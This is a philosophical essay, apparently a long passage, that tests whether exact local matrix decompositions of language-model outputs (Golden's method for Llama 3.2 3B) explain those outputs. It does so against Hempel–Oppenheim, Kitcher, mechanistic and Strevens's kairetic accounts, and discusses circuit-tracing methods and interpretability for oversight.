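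The simplest way to state Golden's result as an explanation is "At this input, **y** = **Jx**", with all the numbers in **J** written out. This statement and the numbers in **x** together entail the output, but neither is a law, since the statement covers only one input. Hempel and Oppenheim exclude such complete self-explanations. "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed" entails that Mary is blonde without explaining it, and adding the law of gravitation as a premise doesn't help.

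Rewording the premise as "For every **x**, if **x** is this input, then the output is **Jx**" doesn't help either. The reworded premise is universal in form but equivalent to the statement about the one input, and Hempel and Oppenheim exclude such generalisations.

A better attempt generalises over runs of the model: "Whenever Llama 3.2 3B receives this sentence, its output is **Jx**." This holds for any number of runs, including future ones, and follows from how the model works. It is a reasonable derivative law, but **J** is unnecessary, because "Whenever Llama receives this sentence, it ranks 'most' first" predicts the next run equally well. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, reports an example from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger that shows why such laws are unsatisfying. Someone asks why a live oak keeps its leaves in winter, and is told that all live oaks do. Bromberger considers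 this a rejection of the question rather than an answer.

The more ambitious version is "For every **x**, *f*(**x**) = **J**(**x**)**x**". This is general, but whether it rules anything out depends on how we define **J**(**x**). If **J**(**x**) can be any matrix that turns **x** into *f*(**x**), the equation is true of every function at every nonzero input, since the rank-one matrix **M** always satisfies it. The equation can be false if we instead define **J**(**x**) as the matrix we get by freezing the terms on Golden's list and differentiating. For ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1) at *x* = 3, this gives 6, but the network outputs 5. So with Golden's definition, the general premise rules out some networks, and the deduction needs that premise.

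Most of the information is in the other premise, the value of **J**(**x**) at the actual input. For the eight-token sentence about the bridge, this value consists of about 75 million numbers. The general premise, the law, fits on one line and is the same for every sentence, so if Llama continues two sentences with different words, the explanations differ only in their conditions.

We can't dismiss the account just because its conditions contain so much of the answer. According to a theorem that Hempel and Oppenheim state without proof, any explanation of a particular fact that needs its conditions involves some self-explanation. Take the argument "This rod is metal, and all metals conduct electricity, so this rod conducts electricity." Its conclusion is logically equivalent to two claims taken together:

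- The rod is metal or it conducts.
- The rod is not metal or it conducts.

The first claim follows from the condition that the rod is metal, and the second follows from the law. Hempel and Oppenheim found no principled limit on how much self-explanation to allow, so they set none. Golden's account is an extreme case of self-explanation. Anyone who asks why Llama produced this output will next have to ask why **J** had these values, and the equation doesn't explain them.

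### Could the explanation have been a prediction?

Hempel and Oppenheim do require that it be possible to verify the conditions without also verifying the explanandum. They illustrate this with an absurd explanation of the snow on Mount Everest, based on the law that all metals conduct heat well. The law implies the statement *S*, "If the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat well." The condition is "If *S*, then Mount Everest is snowcapped," which is true because Mount Everest is snowcapped. Together, *S* and the condition imply that Mount Everest is snowcapped. But anyone who accepts the law must also accept *S*, so they can verify the condition only by checking whether there is snow on the mountain.

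The matrix **M** fails this test because its formula contains the output. Golden's matrix barely passes. It depends on the weights, gates, attention values and divisors, which someone could in principle record without finishing the calculation. But each layer's frozen values depend on the layers before it, so finding them requires running almost the whole model. Once the last divisor is known, only a division remains to get the output. In practice, Golden runs the whole model before differentiating, and so gets the output before the matrix.

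The account therefore allows prediction only in a weak sense. Someone given **J**(**x**) in advance could multiply it by **x** and get the right output. Salmon points out that every deductive explanation allows this much, because its conclusion follows from its premises. But Hempel and Oppenheim valued explanation because it lets us learn from past events and anticipate new ones. The matrix for the sentence about the bridge doesn't predict the output for any other sentence.

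The region formulas that Chu and colleagues give for piecewise linear networks do much better than a pointwise map. A formula such as "for every input that satisfies these inequalities, the output is **Ax** + **b**" typically covers infinitely many inputs and follows from the network's weights. It also supports counterfactuals, because someone who has it can check whether a new input satisfies the inequalities and then predict the output. These formulas therefore work as derivative laws, while a pointwise map is more like a record of one case, even though both are exact.

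The requirement about verification has a loophole, which Eberle, Kaplan and Montague found in *Hempel and Oppenheim on explanation* (1961). They proved that the formal definition still lets almost any theory explain almost any particular fact. Salmon works through a case in which "Everyone is imperfect" explains why Carl Hempel is male. The argument uses two premises:

- **A law that follows from "Everyone is imperfect".** For any two people, either the first is imperfect, or the second is male if he or she is a philosopher.
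- **A condition.** If W. V. Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male.

The deduction applies the law to Quine and Hempel. If Quine is imperfect, the condition implies that Hempel is male. If Quine is perfect, the law implies that Hempel is male if he is a philosopher, and the condition implies that he is male if he is not. Hempel is male in every case, so the deduction is valid. The condition is true only because Hempel is male, but it passes the test because someone could in principle verify it by discovering that Quine is perfect and Hempel is a philosopher.

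Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, traces the problem to the words "in principle". The facts that verify the condition have to be actual facts, and Quine's perfection isn't one. Kaplan's revised definition allows only conditions made up of plain true statements about particular things, joined by "and", with no "if" or "or". Golden's frozen values have this form, for example "one gate was 0.881 and one attention value was 0.25". The comparison is loose, because Hempel and Oppenheim's formal language has no numbers or functions. Salmon considers the loophole a repairable technical defect and names repairs by Kaplan and Jaegwon Kim. But *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) showed that Kim's version allows very similar trivial explanations.

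### Are the weights already an explanation?

A more direct way to deduce an output is to start from the network's weights. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that this deduction already explains the output, however large the network. Their example is an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms on a four-level scale. To explain one rating, they would list all the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class, then deduce the rating from these premises.

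Erasmus and colleagues treat the statements about how the weights produce an output as law-like. By Hempel and Oppenheim's standards, the weights are facts about a particular object, as a planet's mass is. The law would have to be something like "Whatever image this machine receives, it computes its rating with these weights." This could at best be a derivative law, because it refers to one machine, but it covers images that nobody has tried. Anyone with enough time could use it to predict the rating of a new image. Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value among the premises. The ban on self-explanation rules out that premise, but the deduction works without it.

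The main claim Erasmus and colleagues make is that added complexity never turns an explanation into a non-explanation, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. Suppose we explain why a steel ball rolls across a table towards a magnet by the law that magnets attract ferrous metals. We could replace that law with several more detailed laws that entail it, and add the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The explanation would be harder to understand, but the movement would still follow from laws and conditions. They argue that the same holds for other accounts of explanation, including mechanistic ones.

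On this view, people who say that accurate networks are hard to explain are really complaining that the explanations are hard to understand. Erasmus and colleagues write that "you can explain things you cannot understand". Understanding requires an explanation but also depends on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist doesn't.

They use "interpretation" for the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to make the explanation cover fewer cases. For the network that computes |*x*|, they restrict the explanation to positive inputs, where the rule is *f*(*x*) = *x*. The most extreme restriction is to a single input, which they call a "somewhat trivializing case". Golden's map, which also covers a single input, replaces roughly three billion weights with 75 million numbers. By their definition, it succeeds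 as an interpretation only if someone finds those numbers easier to understand than the weights.

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, we can't object to Golden's map on the grounds that 75 million numbers are too many. But their argument assumes that we start with a genuine explanation, which must include a law under the deductive-nomological model. The full list of weights meets this condition much better than the map does.

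### Premises that make no difference

A valid deduction can also contain irrelevant information. Salmon describes a person who casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, because all salt does, so we can deduce from the spell that this sample would dissolve. Similarly, no man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that a man who takes his wife's pills will not. Both arguments satisfy the 1948 requirements, but neither the spell nor the pills made any difference to the outcome.

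Erasmus and colleagues say that adding claims about hexing to an ordinary explanation of why salt dissolves makes the explanation much worse, but it is still an explanation. They don't think this is a worry for neural networks, because the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way a spell is.

Deriving a large language model's output from an equation probably isn't enough to explain it. When Tigges and colleagues switched off most of the expert neurons' activations in a Qwen model, its predictions got only slightly worse. A derivation from the full list of weights and activations includes the ones they switched off and doesn't distinguish them from the ones that matter, so we would need experiments to find out whether a particular output depends on any of them.

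Exact matrices have their own version of the hexed salt. The unit that multiplies 2 by 3 has the exact row (0, 2), since 0 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 6. The row (3, −2) gives zero at this input, so we can add any multiple of it without changing the result. If we add a thousand times (3, −2), we get (3000, −1998), which is still exact:

3000 × 2 − 1998 × 3 = 6

The added thousand contributes nothing to the output, just as the spell does nothing to make the salt dissolve. Similar additions can be made to every row of Llama's matrix without changing the output. Golden's method picks one of the many matrices that give the exact output, but the output could be deduced equally well from any of the others.

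### Does the recipe unify anything?

Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, offers a different account of explanation, meant to avoid such problems. On this account, scientists explain by deriving many facts from a few argument patterns that they use repeatedly. Kitcher develops this account in detail in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. An argument pattern consists of sentences with blanks (such as "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*"), instructions for filling the blanks (here, *A* must be the name of an allele, a variant of a gene), and a statement of which sentences are premises and which follow from them.

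According to Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, a set of patterns is more unifying when it yields conclusions about a wide range of phenomena, needs few kinds of premises, and has stringent patterns, meaning ones that tightly restrict what can fill their blanks. Newtonian mechanics does well on all three because it covers planets, projectiles and tides with the same few laws, and only quantities such as masses, positions and velocities can fill the blanks.

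This account also deals with hexed salt. If we explain why some salt dissolves by saying it was hexed, we need a second pattern for salt that nobody hexed. A single pattern based on the chemistry of salt covers both cases, so the set that contains it is more unified.

Prasetya uses Kitcher's account against the indefeasibility thesis. If explaining means deriving much from little, then complexity does count against an explanation. The mammogram network covers only one kind of image, and every weight is another premise. Prasetya considers it gerrymandering to join all the weights into one long sentence and call it a single premise. The network is therefore explainable in Hempel's sense but not in Kitcher's. The one exception Prasetya allows is that a smaller set of principles might yield all the weights. The training program partly fits this description, since it is short and produces the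 weights, but it also needs the training data, which for a language model takes up far more space than the weights.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, give two answers. The first is that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. Kitcher's own derivations are deductions, and Prasetya accepts that complexity does not harm deductive-nomological explanations. But Kitcher's account rejects the hexed-salt derivation only because it belongs to a less unified set, so this answer implies that the spell explains why the salt dissolved.

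Their second answer is that unification is a property of whole theories, and that AI research has unifying patterns. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce error, applies to many different networks. The mammogram network's 18-layer design can also sort ordinary photographs into more than 1,000 categories. Interpretability methods, such as approximating a network with a decision tree, work on many networks too. This is a good reply if we want to explain why networks learn, or why a type of network suits a type of task. It doesn't answer Prasetya's objection about a single rating, because we can't derive one mammogram's rating from gradient descent without the weights or the training data.

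Golden's method could be one of these unifying patterns. Written in Kitcher's style, it is:

1. Network *N* consists of linear steps and steps of the form **A**(**x**)**x**.
2. At input **x**\*, the matrices **A**(**x**\*) have the values *V*.
3. Freezing them at *V* and differentiating gives the matrix **J**.
4. So the output of *N* at **x**\* is **Jx**\*.

This single pattern covers a wide range, since Golden used it on six families of models and it works for any sentence. The difficulty is whether it is stringent enough. Kitcher recognised that a sufficiently permissive pattern fits everything. We can derive every fact from the pattern "*P*, therefore *P*", but it explains none of them because anything can replace *P*. In *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, Roland discusses the related worry that someone too eager for unity will impose artificial structure on the world, and finds Kitcher's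 response unsatisfactory.

Whether Golden's pattern fits a network depends on which terms we may freeze. The unit ReLU(*x* − 1) has a bias and outputs 2 at *x* = 3. If we may write the unit as a multiplier times *x* and freeze the multiplier at 2/3, the pattern fits, since 2/3 × 3 = 2. We could do the same for any function at any nonzero input, so a pattern that allowed this would be almost as empty as "*P*, therefore *P*". Golden allows only certain terms to be frozen, such as gates, attention values and normalisation divisors. Under this restriction, the pattern doesn't fit networks with biases, so it isn't empty. But the restriction doesn't specify which factor of a product to freeze, and different choices give different matrices.

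Even the strict version does little to reduce how much we must take as given. In Newtonian mechanics, we describe a planet with seven numbers: one for mass, three for position and three for velocity. With those numbers for every body in the solar system, we can derive where the planets will be for a very long time. Golden's pattern uses 75 million numbers to derive the 3,072 numbers of one output, and each new sentence requires a new set. After about 40 sentences of eight tokens, the maps together contain more numbers than the model has weights, even though the same weights cover every sentence. If we derive the frozen values from the weights instead of taking them as given, we no longer need a new set of numbers for each sentence, but then the weights provide the unification and the map is a step in the calculation.

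### Which way does the explanation run?

A further objection applies equally to the map and the list of weights. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. Given the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both deductions are valid, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres high. Salmon, who credits the example to Bromberger, suggests that the difference is causal, because the pole causes the shadow and not vice versa.

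We can reverse Golden's equation in the same way. When a Swish unit's input is 2, its multiplier is 0.881 and its output is 1.76. We can deduce the input from the multiplier and the output, but the output does not explain why the input was 2.

A law that supports reliable predictions doesn't solve this problem. Salmon's example is a barometer whose reading drops sharply before a storm. We can predict the storm from the reading, but the reading doesn't explain it, because the weather conditions cause both. The same applies to two copies of Llama on different computers. If they always give the same output for the same sentence, we can predict the second copy's output from the first's, but the first's output doesn't explain the second's. The outputs match because both copies have the same weights and received the same sentence.

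Kitcher's answer to the flagpole problem is that we already derive the heights of things from how they were made, which also works for poles that cast no shadow, so deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without adding any conclusions. Barnes (1992) argues that unification can't account for the direction of explanation in general. The difficulty arises with a machine that triples numbers, where one pattern derives every output by multiplying the input by 3, and another derives every input by dividing the output by 3. The patterns are equally simple and cover the same cases. To know that only the first explains anything, we have to know that the machine computes the output from the input.

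## Does an exact decomposition describe the mechanism?

We have to look inside a machine to find out whether it multiplies by 3 or divides by 3. On the mechanistic view, an explanation describes what we would find there. Machamer, Darden and Craver developed this view in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) for neurobiology and molecular biology, where universal laws are rare. For example, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, but biologists can still explain how a cell makes a protein.

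Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change from start to finish. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules, which drift across the gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. Organisation matters because the cells must be close together and the steps must happen in order. We can write a mechanism as A → B → C, where each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation is incomplete.

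### Why accurate equations may not explain

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), argues that a model can predict a system very well without explaining it. The main example is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. They describe the nerve impulse, a brief swing in voltage that occurs when sodium and potassium ions cross a nerve cell's membrane. The equations contain a separate current for each kind of ion. The potassium current is

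*G n*<sup>4</sup>(*V* − *V*<sub>K</sub>)

The bracket measures how strongly potassium tends to flow, and *G n*<sup>4</sup> is the conductance, or how easily the membrane lets potassium through. The quantity *n* changes with voltage and time, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose its equation to fit their measurements.

Hodgkin and Huxley derived the shape, speed and threshold of the impulse from these equations, and they won a Nobel Prize for the work. But they wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well. Their equations did not explain why the conductance changes. Later researchers found that the ions pass through channels in certain proteins. A change in voltage pushes on a charged part of the protein, which turns and opens the channel.

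An exact local decomposition resembles this sum of currents. Suppose we record every conductance at one instant and treat it as a constant. Each current is then a fixed number times a voltage difference, and the currents add up exactly to the total flow of ions at that instant. Golden likewise treats attention values, gates and divisors as constants. Hodgkin and Huxley also had equations for how the conductances change, but Craver thinks even those equations only describe the changes.

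Craver also proposes tests for telling real parts from convenient fictions. Independent methods should detect a real part, and researchers should be able to use it to change other things. The part must also be relevant to the phenomenon, which experiments can check by changing either one and observing the other. For example, blocking a cell's sodium channels changes the impulse, and injecting current to set off an impulse changes the channels' conductance.

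Such experiments need careful controls. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that damage to a brain region can disrupt a memory merely because a neighbouring region swells. A region can also become active during remembering merely because it receives signals from the regions responsible.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the mechanistic view into a requirement for models. (This Kaplan is not the logician who revised Hempel and Oppenheim's definition.) A model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those things. A model that doesn't meet this requirement only redescribes the phenomenon.

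### A single matrix has no layers

Golden's map for a token is a single matrix from the input embedding to the output vector. An example with two machines, each made of two blocks, shows what this matrix leaves out. As in a transformer, each block computes something from the current value and adds the result to that value.

| | First block adds | Second block adds | Value, starting from 1 | With the second block switched off |
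|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine A** | 1 times the value | 2 times the value | 1 → 2 → 6 | 2 |
| **Machine B** | 2 times the value | 1 times the value | 1 → 3 → 6 | 3 |

Both machines multiply their input by 6, so they have the same map from input to output. We can't tell from the map which machine we have, or what would happen if we switched off a block.

The matrix for Llama 3.2 3B combines the frozen blocks of 28 layers in the same way. None of its entries stands for a layer or an attention head, so it fails Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Siegel and Craver call a model phenomenal if it describes a system's inputs and outputs but none of its internal causal structure. One of Craver's examples is Ptolemy's model of the planets, which predicts their positions on any night, whereas Golden's matrix applies to only one sentence.

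Adding up the tokens' contributions doesn't reveal the organisation either. In Craver's account, a mechanism's behaviour is more than the sum of what its parts do, and swapping the parts usually disrupts it. The tokens' contributions, however, can be added in any order to get the same output.

A defender could reply that we can explain an event without describing the system's parts. In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why the balloon popped, even though it doesn't refer to molecules. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, which requires describing the molecules. Siegel and Craver call the first explanation etiological, because it cites earlier causes, and the second constitutive, because it cites parts.

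A map from a prompt's words to a model's output could in principle give an etiological explanation, because the words are earlier causes of the output. But the gas law explains the popping because it correctly describes how the volume changes when someone changes the temperature, whereas Golden's matrix generally gives the wrong output when someone changes a word. The defence works better for the piecewise linear networks that Chu and colleagues studied, because the formulas for those networks stay correct throughout a region.

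### Layer by layer, with the attention frozen

We can keep more of the mechanism by not multiplying the layers together. Golden reports that the frozen attention and feed-forward blocks reproduce their own outputs in every layer. A layer-by-layer account would distinguish the two machines, because it would list the factors as 2 then 3 for machine A and 3 then 2 for machine B. Its terms correspond to real parts of the network, in the right order, so it meets the first half of Kaplan and Craver's requirement, but not the second.

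Consider an attention head that reads from two tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each token supply a single number, or value, instead of a vector. The values are 1 and 3, and the head gives the tokens attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Its output is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2

In the frozen account, the first token contributed 0.9 and the second 0.3. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the weights were 0.9 and 0.1.

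The head calculated the weights by scoring each token and applying softmax to the scores. Scores of 2.2 and 0 give these weights. If a change to the prompt lowered the first score to 0 and left the values alone, the weights would both be 0.5 and the output would be 2. The frozen account would still give 1.2, because it doesn't include how the weights depend on the prompt.

Two different heads could also have the same frozen account. One might always give 90% of its attention to the previous token. Another might attend to whichever earlier name matches the current one, which in this text happens to be the previous token. An overseer can't tell from the contributions 0.9 and 0.3 whether the model relied on a word's position or its meaning. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have the same gap, since they also freeze attention.

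### Tracing why a head attends

The formula for the scores is no secret, but we still need to know which earlier parts of the network made the first score high. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace this with a method called ACC++, after "attention-causal communication". When a head at token *d* attends to token *s*, the score is

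score = **x**<sub>*d*</sub><sup>T</sup> **Ω** **x**<sub>*s*</sub>

Each **x** is the vector at one of the two tokens, and **Ω** is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. ACC++ then works as follows:

1. It splits the vector **x**<sub>*d*</sub> into the outputs of all the earlier components (embeddings, attention heads and feed-forward networks), which add up to it exactly.
2. It uses singular value decomposition to split **Ω** into directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and the contributions of all the candidates add up exactly to the score.
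3. It ranks the candidates with integrated gradients, according to how much they affect the attention weight.
4. It removes the top candidate, recomputes the softmax, and repeats this until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The candidates it has removed are the signals that it counts as causing the head to attend to *s*.

It does the same for **x**<sub>*s*</sub>. If a signal came from another attention head, ACC++ then traces why that head attended where it did, and continues back through the network.

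Suppose the score of 2.2 is the sum of 1.5 from an earlier head, 0.5 from an embedding and 0.2 from a feed-forward network, and the threshold for the attention weight is 0.75. Removing the earlier head's signal lowers the score to 0.7 and the attention weight to 0.67, which is below the threshold, so the search stops. ACC++ uses an exact sum, as Golden does, but it lets the attention weight change and measures the result.

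Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on indirect object identification, the task with Sara and Courtney. For GPT-2 small, the average graph had 85 points and 154 connections, down from 205 and 639 with an earlier version of the method. For Gemma 2 2B, connections fell from 7,086 to 215.

They also had a language model write a short description of each signal, based on texts where the signal was strong. A language model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had descriptions that passed a statistical test, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M (another small model) and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test only checks that a description does better than chance, so a description that passes may still be poor.

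ACC++ traces one prompt at a time, but the traces fall into clear groups. GPT-2 identifies the right name in different ways depending on the order of the names, while Pythia's circuits depend on smaller differences in wording. When the task is given in other languages, the models reuse many of the same components but often send different signals between them. A single task can therefore involve several mechanisms, and one circuit for all the prompts would fail to distinguish them. These results also show that explaining one output can reveal a mechanism that the model also uses on other prompts.

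ACC++ fills only some of the gaps. It can identify a feed-forward network as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace how the network produced that signal. Its threshold also applies to the attention weight, not the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on answers separately by removing some of the signals, which often measurably changed how well the models did the task.

### How much detail is enough?

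Even if a missing arrow is a defect, the best explanation may not include every detail. Craver calls an explanation ideally complete if it includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon, but he expects such an explanation to be too unwieldy for people to use. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) argues that even an ideally complete explanation leaves things out, because it has to pick out the parts and powers that produce a general phenomenon.

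Critics have sometimes attributed a stronger view to the mechanists. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross takes Kaplan and Craver to hold that a model explains more as it includes more relevant details. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding that more details are always better. Siegel and Craver say the requirement is only that a model reveal some details of the mechanism.

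Ross also rejects the requirement itself, arguing that some mathematical models in neuroscience explain without fitting the mechanist framework. If Ross is right, Golden's matrix could fail the requirement and still explain something. But the models Ross defends describe how a system behaves under many conditions, while the matrix describes only one case.

Which details are relevant depends on what we want to explain. To explain all 3,072 numbers in Llama's output vector to the last digit, we would need almost every weight. To explain why Llama ranked "most" above "only", we would probably need far fewer. Erasmus and colleagues consider a full list of the weights a mechanistic explanation too. Such a list includes every connection, but it doesn't show which parts matter for the ranking.

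Leaving out details doesn't always make an account more general. Machamer and colleagues give the example of DNA → RNA → protein, which holds for most protein synthesis in most species. RNA → protein is just as abstract but applies only to some viruses. Similarly, when Golden reduces the matrices to lists of words such as "bridge" and "most", the result is much shorter but still covers only one sentence.

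Every mechanistic explanation also has to stop at some level. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions and leave quantum physics to others. Machamer and colleagues think the stopping point depends on the field, and Siegel and Craver leave open whether there is a correct one. Someone studying a network could stop at attention heads, neurons or individual weights.

Freezing the attention values removes a step between two parts of the network that Golden's account already includes. The attention value of 0.9 has a cause at the same level as the head, which is the vectors that earlier parts of the network produced. A defender of Golden could say that the account stops at the frozen values, but a biologist who stops at the sodium channel, without asking what its atoms consist of, still has to explain what opens it.

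### Does safety require the whole mechanism?

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that to use a network safely, we need to understand its functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together. Nobody can test every input a system might receive, so we need another basis for predicting how it will respond to new ones. Explanations of single outputs don't provide this, and collecting many of them may only give us unconnected facts. Kästner and Crook cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which expects overseers of high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies.

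One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. If someone sticks the label "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the image would point to the label but wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that other written labels may also cause CLIP to misclassify images.

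Their main case study is of curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced a circuit through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, in which simple edge detectors feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. They checked that the curve detectors responded to curves of any colour, not just to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did. Nobody could build a working network from Golden's matrix in this way, because the matrix doesn't specify how to process any other input.

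Kästner and Crook accept that some methods explain particular outputs well enough, and that mechanistic research is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. An investigator who has to reconstruct a single incident could therefore have good reason to use a local account.

They also respond to the objection that large networks have too many parameters to study. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network. Another objection is that companies release new models faster than anyone can study them. They reply that findings may carry over from one model to the next, and that a slow requirement would give democratic politics time to react. The ACC++ results make it less certain that findings will carry over, since GPT-2 and Pythia rely on different cues for the same task.

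A more serious problem is that the manual circuit in Zhang and colleagues' experiments reproduced few of GPT-2's errors. Safety depends heavily on a system's errors, so a description of its functional organisation can leave out what an overseer most needs to know. The researchers captured many more of the errors by adding heads to the circuit, but they chose those heads using errors that GPT-2 had already made.

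### An explanation without gaps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition of what interpretability researchers should look for. They set four conditions:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself, and not about the software around it.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to useful fictions.
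- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows a continuous chain from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps".
- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show that it is wrong.

The layer-by-layer version of Golden's map meets the first condition. It does well on the second because it uses the network's own weights and the values that actually occurred. It fails the third because it doesn't explain its frozen terms.

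Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs if its intermediate values also closely match the network's at every layer.

Matching intermediate values on a single input is too easy a test. The layer-by-layer map passes it almost perfectly because Golden took the frozen terms from the same run. An attribution graph with error terms does too, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that such an exact match doesn't show that the mechanism is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to have the right causal structure. That requirement rules out the frozen account, which has no arrow from the prompt to the attention weights.

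A strict ban on gaps would also rule out most published circuits. The manual circuit for the task with Sara and Courtney doesn't explain what the feed-forward networks contribute, and neither does ACC++. Machamer and colleagues are more lenient and allow incomplete descriptions, as well as schemas that researchers can fill in later. On their view, the frozen account could be an early sketch of a mechanism, as long as nobody mistakes it for the finished explanation.

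The requirement that an explanation refer to real things is also hard to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has an ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and that researchers should try to match it. But they admit that the methods for finding these structures rest on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction. They also accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. If two methods give different features, it may be hard to tell which features really exist in the network.

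Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that requiring an explanation to be model-level creates another problem for overseers. The system around a language model may call it hundreds of times, give it tools or connect it to other models. If an AI agent deletes the wrong file, the cause might be an instruction that the surrounding software left out, and even a perfect account of the network's calculations wouldn't explain the omission.

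## Does the decomposition identify what made the difference?

When an AI agent deletes the wrong file, billions of calculations take place between its prompt and the deletion. Each may have changed some number along the way, but most of them probably made no difference to whether the agent deleted the file. Someone investigating the incident wants to find the ones that did. Strevens's kairetic account of explanation includes a procedure for finding them.

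An example Hilary Putnam published in 1975 shows why philosophers wanted such a procedure. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg, 15/16 inch on each side, fits through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board and deduce that the peg will not go through the round hole. Putnam thought this deduction was at best a terrible explanation. A good explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg's diagonal, about 1.3 inches, is too long for the round hole.

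The deductive view gives no way to rank these two explanations, because the outcome follows from both. Weslake, a philosopher of science, asks why one sound deduction should explain an event better than another if both justify the same expectation. The 75 million numbers in Golden's map for an eight-token sentence are like the physicist's list of particles. If the kairetic procedure works, it should take us from such a list to something like Putnam's geometry.

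### Removing what the outcome does not need

Strevens set out the account in a 2004 paper and developed it in the book *Depth* (2008). The procedure has three parts:

1. **Start with a causal model of the event.** This is a set of true statements that entail the event, in a deduction whose steps match the causal process.
2. **Make the model more abstract.** Delete each statement, or replace it with a vaguer one, as long as the event still follows.
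3. **Keep the model cohesive.** Stop before it combines unrelated ways of producing the event.

The remaining statements describe the difference-makers. In *Depth*, a short article about the book, Strevens (2011) calls the result the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain, or at least highly probable.

*Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) illustrates the procedure with a cannonball that breaks a jar. The ball weighed exactly 2 kg, someone threw it from a certain place at a certain speed, and nothing got in its way. We can't delete the statement about weight, because a 2-gram ball would not have broken the jar. But we can loosen it to "between 1 and 10 kg" (nobody could have thrown a much heavier ball), and it still follows that the jar breaks. So the ball's being fairly heavy made a difference, but its exact weight did not.

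Deleting a factor from a model leaves its value open, which is different from assuming the factor was absent. If we delete gravity, it could have any strength. Very strong gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the jar, so the model no longer implies that the jar broke. Gravity therefore counts as a difference-maker, even if the ball could also have hit the jar in zero gravity.

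In this example, we want to explain why the jar broke, not why each shard flew along a particular path. Strevens points out that to explain the exact paths, we would have to include almost every physical influence, even the slight gravitational pull of a bystander.

### From an exact vector to a choice of word

If the explanandum is the exact output vector, we can't loosen any one of the 75 million entries in Golden's map for eight tokens while keeping the others fixed, because some number in the output would change. But suppose that we only want to explain why Llama ranked "most" above "only". The model computes each word's logit by multiplying the output vector by a row of its final matrix. Let **w** be the row for "most" minus the row for "only". The margin between the two words is then a sum of one number per token:

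margin = Σ **w** · (**J**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>**x**<sub>*i*</sub>)

Eight numbers now do the work of 75 million.

In an invented example, a prompt's five tokens contribute 4.0, 1.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −2.4. The margin is their sum, 3.0, so the model prefers "most". A much weaker statement also entails this preference: the first contribution is at least 2, and the others add up to at least −1.9 (they actually add up to −1.0). This guarantees a margin of at least 0.1, so we don't need to know any of the five numbers exactly to infer which word the model prefers.

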